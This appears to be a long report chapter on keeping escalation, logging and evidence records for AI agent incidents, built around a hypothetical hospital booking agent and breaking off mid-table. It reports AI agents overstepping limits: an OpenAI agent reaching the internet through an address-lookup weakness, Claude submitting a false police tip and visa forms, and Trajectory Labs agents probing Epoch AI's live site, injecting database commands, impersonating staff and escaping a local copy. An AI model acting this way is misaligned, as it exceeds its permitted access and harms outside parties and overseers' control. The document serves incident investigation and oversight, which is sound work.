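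Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The contractor, BAE Systems, had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified when it handed over its work. The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was safe because the type had been flying for some 30 years, and they treated the safety case as a matter of documenting this. The document made matters worse by giving the impression that somebody had tested the assumption. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, easier to understand and focused on the actual risks.

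However, shortening a register does not keep it accurate. The hospital's entry was brief and clear but wrong for a week. A stronger response is to tie each assumption to a live measurement, so that a change in conditions sets off an alarm without anyone rereading the document. Uber did this after the crash by installing a camera system that alerts the operator and reports to a supervisor when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds. It also returned to using two operators.

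A case at OpenAI shows that such a measurement can work well even when the response is slow. The company's research environment was supposed to keep models in training off the internet. On 20 September 2026, an agent used a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to examine it three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before the company stopped it. OpenAI has since built a central control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, although a person or an automated system still has to give that order.

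Live measurements cost money and produce false alarms, so a hospital could not use one for every assumption. It would do best to start with assumptions that have no other safeguard behind them, such as the one about the clerk's check.

The indicator would also have to measure the assumption itself, not something that resembles it. For instance, an indicator based on a `user_confirmed` field that stores every button press would have counted the clerk's click on "Acknowledge" as an approval. A sound indicator would count a cancellation as approved only if the log held an earlier approval for that booking number.

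## Records of approvals, warnings and escalation

On Friday 27 February, four days before the mass cancellation, a hospital clerk reported that the booking agent had cancelled three genuine appointments. The IT support desk closed the ticket as user error that afternoon. Investigators can use the escalation record of such a warning to find out whether the organisation knew of a danger, who could have acted and why they did not.

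An organisation can "know" something in several senses. A warning may be in a database that nobody reads, a junior employee may have read it, or a manager with the power to act may have understood it. At the hospital, the support desk knew about the three cancellations and the outpatient manager knew that the agent could temporarily cancel without approval, but nobody connected the two facts because nobody knew both.

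### The path of one warning

A signal is the first observable sign of a danger, and an alert brings it to someone's attention. In triage, someone judges how urgent the alert is. A ticket tracks the problem until someone closes it, and a hand-over transfers responsibility for the problem to another person or team. Someone then decides what to do. In the follow-up, someone checks whether the decision took effect and solved the problem.

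| Step | What to record | The hospital's record for 27 February |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | What happened, when, and which bookings or log entries it concerns | 11:20: a clerk finds that three genuine bookings have gone |
| Alert | Who or what raised it, the original words and the recipient | 11:25: the clerk emails the support desk: "The agent cancelled three people who aren't duplicates" |
| Triage | Urgency, who judged it and the evidence they checked | 11:45: low urgency; no evidence listed |
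| Ticket | Category, related tickets and every later edit | "Booking error"; no mention of the agent |
| Hand-over | Who passed it on, who accepted it and what they received | None |
| Decision | Who decided, on what authority and for what reason | 14:05: a technician closes it as "user error: clerk must have approved these" |
| Follow-up | What someone did, whether it worked and the reply to the reporter | The clerk restores the three bookings by hand; no reply |

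The technician's reason is the most useful entry. It relied on the assumption in the hospital's register that a clerk approves every cancellation, which had been false since 24 February. The technician used that assumption to dismiss a report that contradicted it, and did not check the activity log, which would have shown that nobody had approved the three cancellations.

The ticket's category also left out the agent, so a manager who searched on Monday for tickets about the agent would have found nothing. The clerk's original email did mention the agent, so the record should keep the reporter's own words alongside the support desk's summary.

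### Closed alerts, waivers and informal concerns

Most alerts end without action, often rightly. The record of a closed alert needs the reason for closing it, the supporting evidence and the name of the person or rule that closed it. Software that merges repeated alerts or discards low-scoring ones also makes triage decisions, so it should log the rule it applied.

A waiver is a decision not to apply a rule in a particular case. The permission of 24 February was in effect a waiver because it suspended the clerk's check for the data migration. The hospital recorded who approved it and when it should end, but not who accepted the extra risk or what would replace the clerk's check. If the form had included a field for a replacement check, the manager would have had to choose one or write "none".

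Approvals often have conditions, such as an end date, a limit on numbers or a test to complete first. Each condition needs an owner, a deadline and evidence that someone met it. The end date on the February permission had no owner, so it had no effect on the software.

Staff often raise concerns in conversation or in vague terms. Before the GPT-4o update, for example, testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off. Whoever hears such a concern should write it down with the date, even if no measurement supports it yet. The approval record should also include objections that the decision-maker overruled, because investigators may otherwise conclude that nobody disagreed.

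Outsiders may notice a problem before the organisation does. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A patient who calls about a missing appointment probably won't know that an AI agent was involved, so the hospital cannot rely on callers to choose the right category. The hospital should record when a report first reached any part of the organisation, because a letter may spend a week in the complaints office before the booking team hears of it.

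### Measuring the delay

Two intervals help investigators locate the failure:

**Recognition delay = time of recognition − time of first signal**

**Action delay = time of first effective action − time of recognition**

Recognition occurs when someone who can stop the system, or get it stopped, first treats the signal as a possible danger. An action is effective if it reduces that danger. The technician's decision at 14:05 was therefore neither recognition nor effective action. Restoring the three bookings helped those patients but did not stop the agent from cancelling more.

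At 09:40 on 3 March, after calls from two clinics, the outpatient manager realised that the agent was cancelling genuine bookings. At 10:00, an administrator removed the agent's right to cancel bookings without approval. The recognition delay, counted from 11:20 on 27 February, was 3 days, 22 hours and 20 minutes, and the action delay was 20 minutes.

The agent cancelled the 212 appointments during the recognition delay. A better check of the clerk's ticket could have prevented the cancellations, but a faster way to switch the agent off on 3 March could not have. If the booking desk is open from 08:00 to 18:00 on weekdays, the recognition delay included only 18 hours and 20 minutes of working time. Investigators should report both the total delay and the working time, since an agent may keep working at weekends when its supervisors do not.

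The result also depends on the choice of first signal. If the agent made the three cancellations a day before the clerk noticed them, the activity log held an earlier sign that nobody had read. Investigators should name the signal they count from and say who could have seen it. They should also record a separate time for each action, because an organisation may stop a system within minutes but take weeks to tell the people it affected. Some legal reporting deadlines run from one of these times, which gives an organisation a reason to prefer a late date for recognition.

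### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 pm on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited submitting "anything destructive" but did not rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page.

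Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The recognition delay, counted from the submission, was 72 days. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the police said that Anthropic ended the testing process on the day of the discovery, so the action delay was less than a day for ending the testing and nine days for telling the police. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable, and detection accounts for nearly all of that delay.

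The transcript had been in Anthropic's records since July. Novaknown reports that the company began reviewing old transcripts that month, starting with cybersecurity tests and leaving "lower-risk" ones until last. This order makes sense if the type of test predicts the harm. Internet access would have been a useful second criterion, because an agent with live access can reach a police force even during a routine browsing test. A triage record would show who ranked the tests and whether they had considered internet access.

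Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search for more serious incidents, a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across these in August while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and reported no further cases of similar or worse severity.

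The conclusion that there were "no other cases of similar or worse severity" did not rule out a less severe incident such as the false tip. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes the newly disclosed behaviours as significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents. Investigators should therefore record which transcripts they searched, what they looked for and what the search would have passed over.

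The police had their own warning, a tip submitted without a name or contact details. It was in their records, and the notification email was in a spam folder. Their filter limited the harm by closing the alert automatically, although officers could not have told from the text alone that an AI model had written it.

Anthropic said that it told the police as soon as it had completed its technical review. A review might establish how the model came to submit the form and whether it had submitted others. The police needed much less information to disregard the tip, so Anthropic could have sent them a brief notice first and the full explanation later. To judge the nine-day wait, investigators would need to know who at Anthropic decided on it and what they were waiting for.

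Another of the October disclosures involved a possible earlier warning. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Novaknown cites a report that one was filed in May and 19 in August. If someone at Anthropic noticed the first in May, the escalation record should show why the test could still reach the live form in August; if nobody did, the failure was in detection.

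### Trajectory Labs and a manager's leave

In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) reports that the agents then searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, for benchmark answers that did not exist. They also probed for hidden pages, tried to inject commands into a database and impersonated Epoch staff by name and job title. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports three events and states that the agents accessed no private data.

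Trajectory's own account, published in November, acknowledged a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. An absence like this can interrupt a warning if alerts keep going to the manager's inbox, if a deputy receives them but has no authority to stop a test, or if two colleagues each assume the other is watching. These failures need different fixes, and an investigator cannot determine which one occurred from a calendar entry showing only that the manager was on leave.

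A hand-over record for an absence should name the deputy and list the duties, the open warnings and the decisions the deputy may take alone. It should also give the start and end times of the absence, but it doesn't need the medical reason. The deputy should confirm the record, because the duties are not handed over if the email goes unread. The alerting software can also pass an alert to another person if nobody responds within a set time, and its log would then show where each alert went.

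The case also shows the need for follow-up. Trajectory redirected the agents to a local copy of the website, but they worked out that it was a copy, found the live site's IP address and went back. Neely reports that this happened twice. A ticket marked "agents redirected to local copy" could have been accurate while the danger remained. Before closing it, someone would have needed to confirm from the network logs that the agents could no longer reach the live site.

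Epoch proposed that evaluators obtain informed consent before a test, monitor it actively and report on it fully afterwards. Epoch and Trajectory published their accounts on the same day. Neely argues that each was candid partly because it knew the other would publish, though this is an inference about their motives. Having two sets of records also helps investigators, who can compare Trajectory's account of what the agents did with the requests that reached Epoch's servers.

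### The Cruise robotaxi crash

In the Cruise case, many people recognised the danger within hours, but the company failed when it briefed outsiders. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

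Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response and published the firm's report in January 2024. The firm reviewed more than 200,000 documents, including emails and chat messages, and interviewed 88 people. It found that over 100 employees, some of them senior leaders, knew about the dragging before the company met city, state and federal officials on the morning of 3 October.

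According to the report, Cruise's representatives planned to play the full video at these meetings without explaining it. Poor internet connections hampered the playback or probably kept some officials from seeing the dragging clearly, and the employees who knew about the dragging did not point it out. Cruise also kept giving journalists an account that ended with the first impact.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained it had shown the department the full video on 3 October. The two accounts conflict less than they appear, because Cruise could have played the video without the officials noticing its last few seconds. The department suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

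A briefing record could have settled much of this. It would list the facts the company knew at the time of the meeting, the facts its representatives stated, the material they displayed and any technical problems. It would also show who had checked the stated facts against the known ones. The 100 employees' knowledge did not help the regulators, because nobody was clearly responsible for making sure the most serious fact reached them.

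The firm criticised Cruise's poor leadership and its "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. Later official findings were harsher. In September 2024, the US road safety regulator announced a $1.5 million penalty because Cruise's crash reports had left out the dragging. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. A report that a company commissions about itself can give investigators a detailed chronology, but they should draw their own conclusions about intent.

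### Legal exposure and protected reporting

Detailed warnings can become evidence against the people who wrote or received them. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report may record what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. That information helps prevent another incident, but it is equally useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. A cautious manager might therefore ask staff to raise concerns by phone instead of writing them down. The hospital's clerk might also hesitate to report a wrong cancellation if the support desk was likely to blame the clerk.

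Aviation has dealt with the problem of unshared warnings for fifty years. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to other airlines.

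The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could punish them, so NASA, which has no power to penalise pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days and had no other violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

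A hospital or AI company could copy parts of this arrangement by letting staff report near misses to someone outside their chain of command and promising not to punish honest mistakes. However, an anonymised report is of little use for reconstructing a particular incident, because investigators cannot connect it to a ticket or question its author. The organisation would still need a full escalation record, and could protect the people named in it from discipline for raising a concern in good faith.

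Aviation's protection also mainly covers individuals, whereas an AI developer may worry more about lawsuits against the company. Governments could offer companies some protection for what they report, but protection that is too broad could deprive injured people of the evidence they need. Aviation excludes accidents from its protection, which suggests a workable limit. Governments could protect reports of near misses without preventing an inquiry once serious harm has occurred. US guidance published in October 2026 takes a step in this direction. According to Hoefer, it defines near misses separately and creates voluntary channels for sharing them with three federal agencies.

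Withholding information also carries legal risk. Prosecutors acted against Cruise over what it had left out of a report, and the chat messages that recorded what its employees knew would have existed no matter how little the company told regulators.

### Hindsight and harmless alerts

Once investigators know how an incident ended, the warnings before it look clearer than they did at the time. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Participants read about historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between British and Gurkha forces, and estimated how likely various outcomes had been. Those told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it more likely than the others did, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

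Professional judgement is subject to the same effect. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to assess descriptions of medical care. Some descriptions ended in a temporary injury and others in a permanent one, although the care was identical. The share of "appropriate" ratings was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

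To correct for this at the hospital, investigators should look for every ticket that resembled the clerk's when it arrived, including those that turned out to be false alarms. Suppose staff filed 60 tickets between 5 January and 2 March that blamed the agent for a wrong cancellation, and the agent was at fault in only three. A technician who closed each one as user error would have been right 19 times out of 20, which makes the decision of 27 February easier to understand.

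The decision may still have been a poor one. If checking the activity log takes five minutes, checking all 60 tickets would have taken five hours over eight weeks, a small effort compared with the loss of 212 appointments. The comparison changes if each check takes a day, or if the desk receives thousands of such tickets. Investigators should therefore estimate how much work it would have taken to handle every similar alert the way they now think this one should have been handled.

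Investigators can also test their own judgement by having someone outside the investigation mix the clerk's ticket with the other 59, remove everything written after each one arrived, and ask experienced support staff which they would escalate. If few of them choose the clerk's ticket, the warning was not obvious, and the hospital needs a better triage rule more than a more careful technician.

The count of harmless alerts must also be accurate. Closing a ticket as "user error" does not prove that the user was at fault, and if the hospital counted every closed ticket as a false alarm, it would include the clerk's report of 27 February. Investigators should recheck at least a random sample of the closed tickets against the clinics' registers.

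The first stage of Anthropic's wider search looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, about 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four serious incidents that the company already knew about. Almost all the other flagged transcripts contained no incident of that severity, so someone who read only the transcripts of those four incidents could easily overestimate how clearly the signs pointed to a serious incident.

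## Capturing the records while the system runs

The clerk's ticket of 27 February didn't identify the relevant entries in the activity log, so the hospital's technician would have had to search for them to check the ticket against the log. To prevent this, an organisation has to decide before a system goes live where to record, how to make times comparable and how to link the records.

### Where to record

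The hospital needs at least six recording points, because each one misses something that another can capture.

| Place | What to record there | What it would miss on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Model gateway, a service through which all model calls pass | Input and output of each call, time and caller | Whether the tool did what the model requested |
| Scaffolding | How it assembled the input, and what each filter decided | Changes made to the data outside the agent |
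| Tools, such as the booking database | Each change, with the values before and after | Why the agent made the change |
| Identity system, which manages accounts and rights | Sign-ins, grants, revocations and expiries | What an account did with its rights |
| User interface | Screens displayed and buttons pressed | What the software did after a click |
| Ticketing system | Reports from staff and patients, in their own words | Problems that nobody reported |

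The gateway is often the easiest place to start, because cloud companies offer logging there as a setting. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes logs that record the inputs, outputs and time of each model call, and the user or system that made it. Ordinary network logs are a poor substitute because they can miss harm when a request succeeds technically. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that when an attacker gets a chatbot to reveal another user's data, the network registers a normal request with a success code. The hospital's 212 cancellations also finished without an error.

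Software should write one log entry before an action and another after it. If it writes only afterwards, a crash between the action and the entry can leave cancelled bookings with no record. The hospital also has to decide what the agent does when the log is unavailable. The agent should stop cancelling bookings, because cancellations are hard to undo, but it could continue to read bookings, keep its entries locally and send them later.

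Some activity may bypass the recording points, for instance if a developer's script calls the model directly. The hospital can look for such gaps by checking that the number of model calls recorded at the gateway matches the number on the provider's invoice, and that the number of cancellations under the agent's account matches the number in its activity log. Large developers can have gaps too. In October 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's monitoring had not covered some of its training runs.

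### Synchronising clocks

Within one trace, parent identifiers establish the order of the entries. For events in separate systems, investigators may have only the recorded times to establish the order. Suppose the hospital's identity system recorded that an administrator had revoked the agent's right at 09:13:30 on 3 March, 31 seconds before the cancellations. The booking software would appear to have failed to enforce the revocation. But if the identity system's clock was a minute slow, the revocation happened at 09:14:30, after the cancellations, and the booking software worked correctly.

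Computers commonly correct their clocks with the Network Time Protocol. The computer notes when it sends a request to a time server (T1), the server notes when it receives the request (T2) and when it replies (T3), and the computer notes when the reply arrives (T4). If the messages take equally long in both directions:

**Clock error = ((T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)) ÷ 2**

For example, a computer sends a request at 09:00:00.000 by its own clock. The server receives it at 09:00:02.050 and replies at 09:00:02.060 by the server's clock, and the reply arrives at 09:00:00.110 by the computer's clock. The estimated offset is (2.050 + 1.950) ÷ 2 = 2 seconds, so the computer's clock is two seconds slow. The messages spent a total of 0.1 seconds in transit, so the estimate is wrong by at most 0.05 seconds, however that time was split between the two journeys.

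All the hospital's machines should use the same time source and log the estimated error of their clocks, so that investigators can correct old timestamps. Each machine should also number its entries, because a correction can set a clock back and make a later entry look earlier. The hospital cannot check the clocks on its provider's servers, but it can log when it sent each request and when the response arrived. The model must have run between those two times, whatever time the provider reports.

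### Carrying one identifier through every system

The scaffolding creates a trace identifier when the booking desk sends a request, and web software can pass it along in a standard header called `traceparent`. The identifier tends to get lost where work leaves the agent's own software, so the hospital would have to arrange the following:

- **Booking database.** A column beside each change holds the trace identifier, so anyone who finds booking 60954 cancelled can go straight to the trace.
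- **Permission check.** Its entry holds the trace identifier and the identifier of the grant that allowed the action.
- **User interface.** Each notice carries the identifier and returns it with the user's click.
- **Provider.** The hospital sends its identifier with each model request, if the service accepts one, and stores the provider's own request number.
- **Tickets.** A "report a problem" button beside each booking fills in the identifier. When a patient phones, staff can enter the booking number and let the form find the rest.

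With these links, the technician on 27 February could have followed the ticket to the trace of the three cancellations, and the permission check in that trace to the grant of 24 February. If the change entry for that grant had listed the assumptions it affected, the technician could then have found the register's line "a clerk approves every cancellation". It would have taken a few minutes to discover that the reason for closing the ticket depended on a safeguard the hospital had suspended three days earlier.

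Software can create most of these links automatically. A person has to link a change to an assumption, because it takes judgement to see that a temporary permission undermines a clerk's check. The change form can help by listing the register's entries and requiring the author to select the affected ones or "none".

### How much to record

Suppose a system handles 50,000 sessions a day and each produces 200 kilobytes of logs. Recording all of it takes 10 gigabytes a day, or 1.8 terabytes over 180 days, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. A provider with 100 million sessions a day would need 3.6 petabytes for the same period, 2,000 times as much.

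These figures can multiply if the log stores every model input in full, because an agent's scaffolding usually sends the whole conversation again at each call. If a session has 20 calls and each adds 10 kilobytes, the new text totals 200 kilobytes, but the stored inputs total 10 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 2,100 kilobytes. At that ratio, the 1.8 terabytes would become 18.9. The software can avoid this by storing each piece of text once and listing the pieces that made up each input. It can also keep a hash of each assembled input so that investigators can confirm they have rebuilt it correctly.

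Random sampling saves space but works badly for investigations, because an explanation may depend on several sessions, such as the January task in which an agent saved a misleading note, the overnight import that altered the bookings and the morning task that cancelled them. If the software keeps each session independently with a probability of 10%, the chance of keeping all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The chance of keeping only one or two is 27%, which could be worse than keeping none if the surviving records lead investigators to the wrong cause.

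The software could instead sample whole groups of related sessions. The chance of keeping all three then rises to 10%, if they share an identifier.

| Method | Storage over 180 days | Chance of keeping all three sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Full recording | 1.8 TB | 100% |
| Random 10% of sessions | 180 GB | 0.1% |
| Random 10% of related groups | 180 GB | 10%, if the sessions share an identifier |
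| Event-triggered, if 5% of sessions meet a rule | 90 GB | 100% if the rules cover all three; otherwise some or all are lost |

Random samples are better than event-triggered recording for measuring how often something happens. If one session in 1,000 contains a wrong cancellation, a 10% sample of 50,000 sessions a day will contain about five wrong cancellations a day, enough to estimate the rate within a few weeks. Random samples also provide examples of normal behaviour to compare with an incident, which event-triggered recording tends to leave out.

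Under event-triggered recording, the software keeps a session in full if it meets a rule. This rule would have caught the hospital's incident:

**Keep the complete trace, and every trace linked to it, whenever one task or one account changes or cancels more than 20 bookings within an hour.**

The limit per account matters because an agent might split a large job into many small ones. The rule would have missed the three wrong cancellations reported on 27 February, so the hospital would need a second rule to save the record of every cancellation that had no earlier approval for its booking number. During the migration, that rule would also have saved records of many harmless cancellations, but these would have used disk space and no staff time, because the rule does not alert anyone. An organisation can therefore make its recording rules much broader than its alarm rules.

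A trigger also needs a temporary store of all records. On 3 March, the bulk rule could not have applied before entry 4, when the model asked to cancel 212 bookings. By then the request and the patient list had passed through the system. A seven-day store would take 70 gigabytes and give staff a week to save a session if someone complained. By March it would no longer contain the January task, so the hospital would need another rule to keep any session in which the agent writes to its memory.

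The hospital is small enough that it should record everything the agent does. A provider too large for that could record every action that changes something, add a random sample of the rest and keep a short-term store. The argument against full recording is privacy, because a complete log holds a second copy of patients' details. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between tracing incidents and limiting the personal data collected, and leave organisations to balance the two according to risk and law.

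### Incidents that people notice first

Recording rules and alarms cover only the failures that someone anticipated. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured how many incidents were caught by people rather than alarms. The researchers, several of them at Microsoft, used the company's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. They identified hundreds of thousands of generative AI incidents by the service affected or by words such as "GPT" in the title, excluded those still open, and collected an equal number from other cloud services.

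People, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents and 13.7% of other incidents. The researchers attribute the gap partly to the products being new, since 45.9% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview. Many of the monitors were also adapted from tools for other kinds of service. One monitor in the paper raised an alert if more than 4% of calls failed within an hour. It would not have raised an alert about the booking agent, because the agent's call succeeded.

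The monitors for generative AI also had a higher false alarm rate than those for other services, 11.0% compared with 3.8%. People's reports of generative AI incidents were false alarms less often than the monitors' alerts, in 6.6% of cases, which is a reason not to treat staff complaints as user error by default.

Tickets from people took longer to resolve than those from monitors, and engineers had to reassign more of them to another team (14.3%, compared with 9.3%). A monitor's ticket can include the name of the failing service, diagnostic data and a link to a repair guide, while a person may know only that something looks wrong. A ticket form that automatically adds the trace identifier and system version would give people's reports some of the same advantages.

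The exact percentage may not apply elsewhere. The data come from one company with unusually extensive monitoring, end in early 2024, and cover only detected incidents. Most of the serious cases that the researchers examined in depth were slow services or failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved bad output from a service that appeared to be working, the category closest to the hospital's case. According to the paper, users often identify and report such failures, so a deployer worried about wrong decisions will probably depend on people even more.

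### Guidelines for monitoring

Sidhu and colleagues propose guidelines under five principles: monitoring should be continuous, calibrated, traceable, inclusive of an incident's impact, and protective of privacy by default. Five of the guidelines concern traceability:

| Guideline | What it covers | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime behaviour | Inputs, outputs, model version, configuration and other data from the running system | The activity log for 09:13 to 09:14 |
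| Lifecycle and configuration changes | Time-stamped model updates, fine-tuning, safety-layer changes, tool access and deployment approvals | The grant of 24 February |
| External information | User reports, news coverage, public disclosures and research | Another hospital's report of false duplicates |
| Technical and organisational changes | Updates to safeguards, procedures, oversight structures and risk controls | An instruction to clerks to approve proposals in bulk |
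| Integrity | Detectable alteration, controlled access and a record of who looked | Protection of all the records above |

The fourth guideline is the easiest to neglect. Software can log a new permission automatically, but a manager may send a single email that changes how clerks work. The hospital would need to routinely enter such instructions in the same change record as software updates.

Under the principles of calibration and impact, organisations should also record the number of false positives and false negatives from their monitors, and any rule that suppresses alerts should be open to audit. Once they detect an incident, they should record how many people it affected, how often it occurred, how long it lasted and how severe it was, with times for each indicator. For the hospital, that would mean counting each hour how many patients were still without an appointment, until staff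 had restored the last booking.

Sidhu and colleagues drew most of the guidelines from standards, laws and earlier research, and present them as a starting point. They have not tested whether following the guidelines helps organisations reconstruct incidents better. Under the traceability principle, technical evidence should be connected to organisational records, but none of the principle's five guidelines specifies a shared identifier or a standard for clocks. An organisation could therefore follow all five and still be unable to match a ticket to the corresponding trace.

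### What eleven developers say they monitor

Sidhu and colleagues also examined the published safety and security frameworks of eleven AI developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. They judged whether each framework described each practice explicitly, mentioned it only vaguely or omitted it.

| Practice | Developers with an explicit description |
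|---|---|
| Rewards for people who report security flaws | 8 of 11 |
| Monitoring of users | 7 of 11 |
| Channels for reporting problems | 6 of 11 |
| Monitoring of outputs | 6 of 11 |
| Internal escalation or whistleblowing | 4 of 11 |
| Tracing outputs or use downstream | 2 of 11 |

Only Microsoft and NVIDIA have an explicit entry for downstream use. Microsoft offers tools that let customers monitor their own applications, and NVIDIA describes watermarks that identify AI-generated output. Many of the frameworks mention logs of prompts, model calls or infrastructure changes, and about half describe a dedicated incident response process.

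The survey covers public documents, so an omission does not show that a developer lacks a practice. For example, it classifies Anthropic's framework as not covering user monitoring, although the paper's own summary mentions background monitoring and keeping logs for it. A developer may also describe a practice that it carries out badly. The categories mostly concern how developers detect problems, so a hospital choosing a supplier would still have to ask whether the supplier could reconstruct a particular action from six weeks ago.

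### The US practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary advice on this subject, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The title uses "super intelligence" because a presidential order of 29 September directs federal agencies to write that term in place of "artificial intelligence", as Robinson (2026) explains in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say they may also apply to deployers.

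One of the ten practices covers collecting, retaining and analysing evidence, and two cover monitoring for unexpected activity and securing the monitors. According to Hoefer, developers should keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what their agents did, analyse root causes and write after-action reports. Several of the preparatory measures also make recording easier. Developers should route any necessary network access through a monitored gateway and confine communication between agents to intended channels, which leaves fewer places to watch. They should also expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, so a logging system that an agent can reach needs protection from the agent as well as from outsiders.

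The agencies define a "control incident" as a significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the policies or controls its operator imposed. An action that results from an attacker's planted instruction does not count as uninstructed. To classify an event, investigators therefore also need a record of the operator's exact words and all other text that could have directed the agent.

The hospital's case would be hard to classify even with those records. The booking desk told the agent to "clear" duplicates, so the cancellations could be a mistaken attempt to follow an instruction. But they also broke the rule on approval, and the agencies list exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error as one form a control incident can take. The leftover permission was such a misconfiguration, but it is debatable whether the agent exploited it or merely used it.

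The detailed technical guidance is still being developed. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants and listed monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for further work.

### Testing whether the records work

An organisation can test whether its records are good enough by choosing a real action from last month at random and trying to explain it. This is a fairer test than the drills and simulations the agencies recommend, because staff who prepare a drill may switch on extra logging for it.

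1. **Choose the action from the tool's own records.** At the hospital, this means picking a cancellation from the booking database. A choice from the agent's log would exclude any action that the log had missed.
2. **Give the task to someone who did not build or run the agent.** That person receives the booking number and the time of the change, and has a fixed period, such as four hours, to explain it.
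3. **Require a record for every answer.** The tester establishes who asked for the cancellation, what the model received, which versions were running, which grant allowed the action, who approved it and what the screen displayed. A colleague's recollection does not count.
4. **Include the provider.** The tester requests the provider's records through the normal support channel and notes how long they take to arrive.
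5. **Give each gap an owner and a deadline.** The organisation repeats the test after the repair and after any major change.

Reconstructing one action successfully proves little about the rest. If testers reconstruct 20 randomly chosen cancellations without a failure, the hospital can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of its cancellations cannot be reconstructed. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 successes in a row. A single failure can be informative immediately, because the same field is probably missing from the records of every similar action.

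US authorities have begun to ask similar questions. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* reports that CISA, in its August 2026 logging guidance, asks whether an agency could use its logs to detect an attack and reconstruct what happened. The guidance also includes two self-assessment tools. On 3 December 2026, the US attorney general told federal prosecutors in a memo to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its people and its AI systems did. According to Robinson, the memo's sample questions include whether independent staff can rebuild an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies. The memo creates no new legal duties and prescribes no method of record-keeping, but a company could answer such questions better with dated test results than with only a logging policy.

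The hospital could have run such a test on Monday 2 March, using one of the previous week's cancellations. The tester would have looked for a clerk's approval, found none, and traced the permission check to the 24 February grant, which was still active after its planned expiry.

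## Protecting the records and freezing them after an incident

Suppose the systems administrator who gave the booking agent its temporary permission can also edit the hospital's permission record. The administrator could change the expiry date from 27 February to 31 March to make the agent's access on 3 March look authorised. The hospital therefore needs to store its records so that investigators can detect such a change. After an incident, it also has to save them before routine deletion or a repair destroys them.

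### Hashes and hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash, and nobody has found a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the new record and the previous entry's hash. This toy version uses a remainder instead of SHA-256, so that the arithmetic is easy to check:

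**Hash = remainder when (7 × previous hash + number in the record) is divided by 97**

Suppose the hospital logs three numbers for 3 March. The first entry has no predecessor, so its "previous hash" is 0.

| Record | Number | Original hash | Hash if someone changes the approvals to 212 |
|---|---|---|---|
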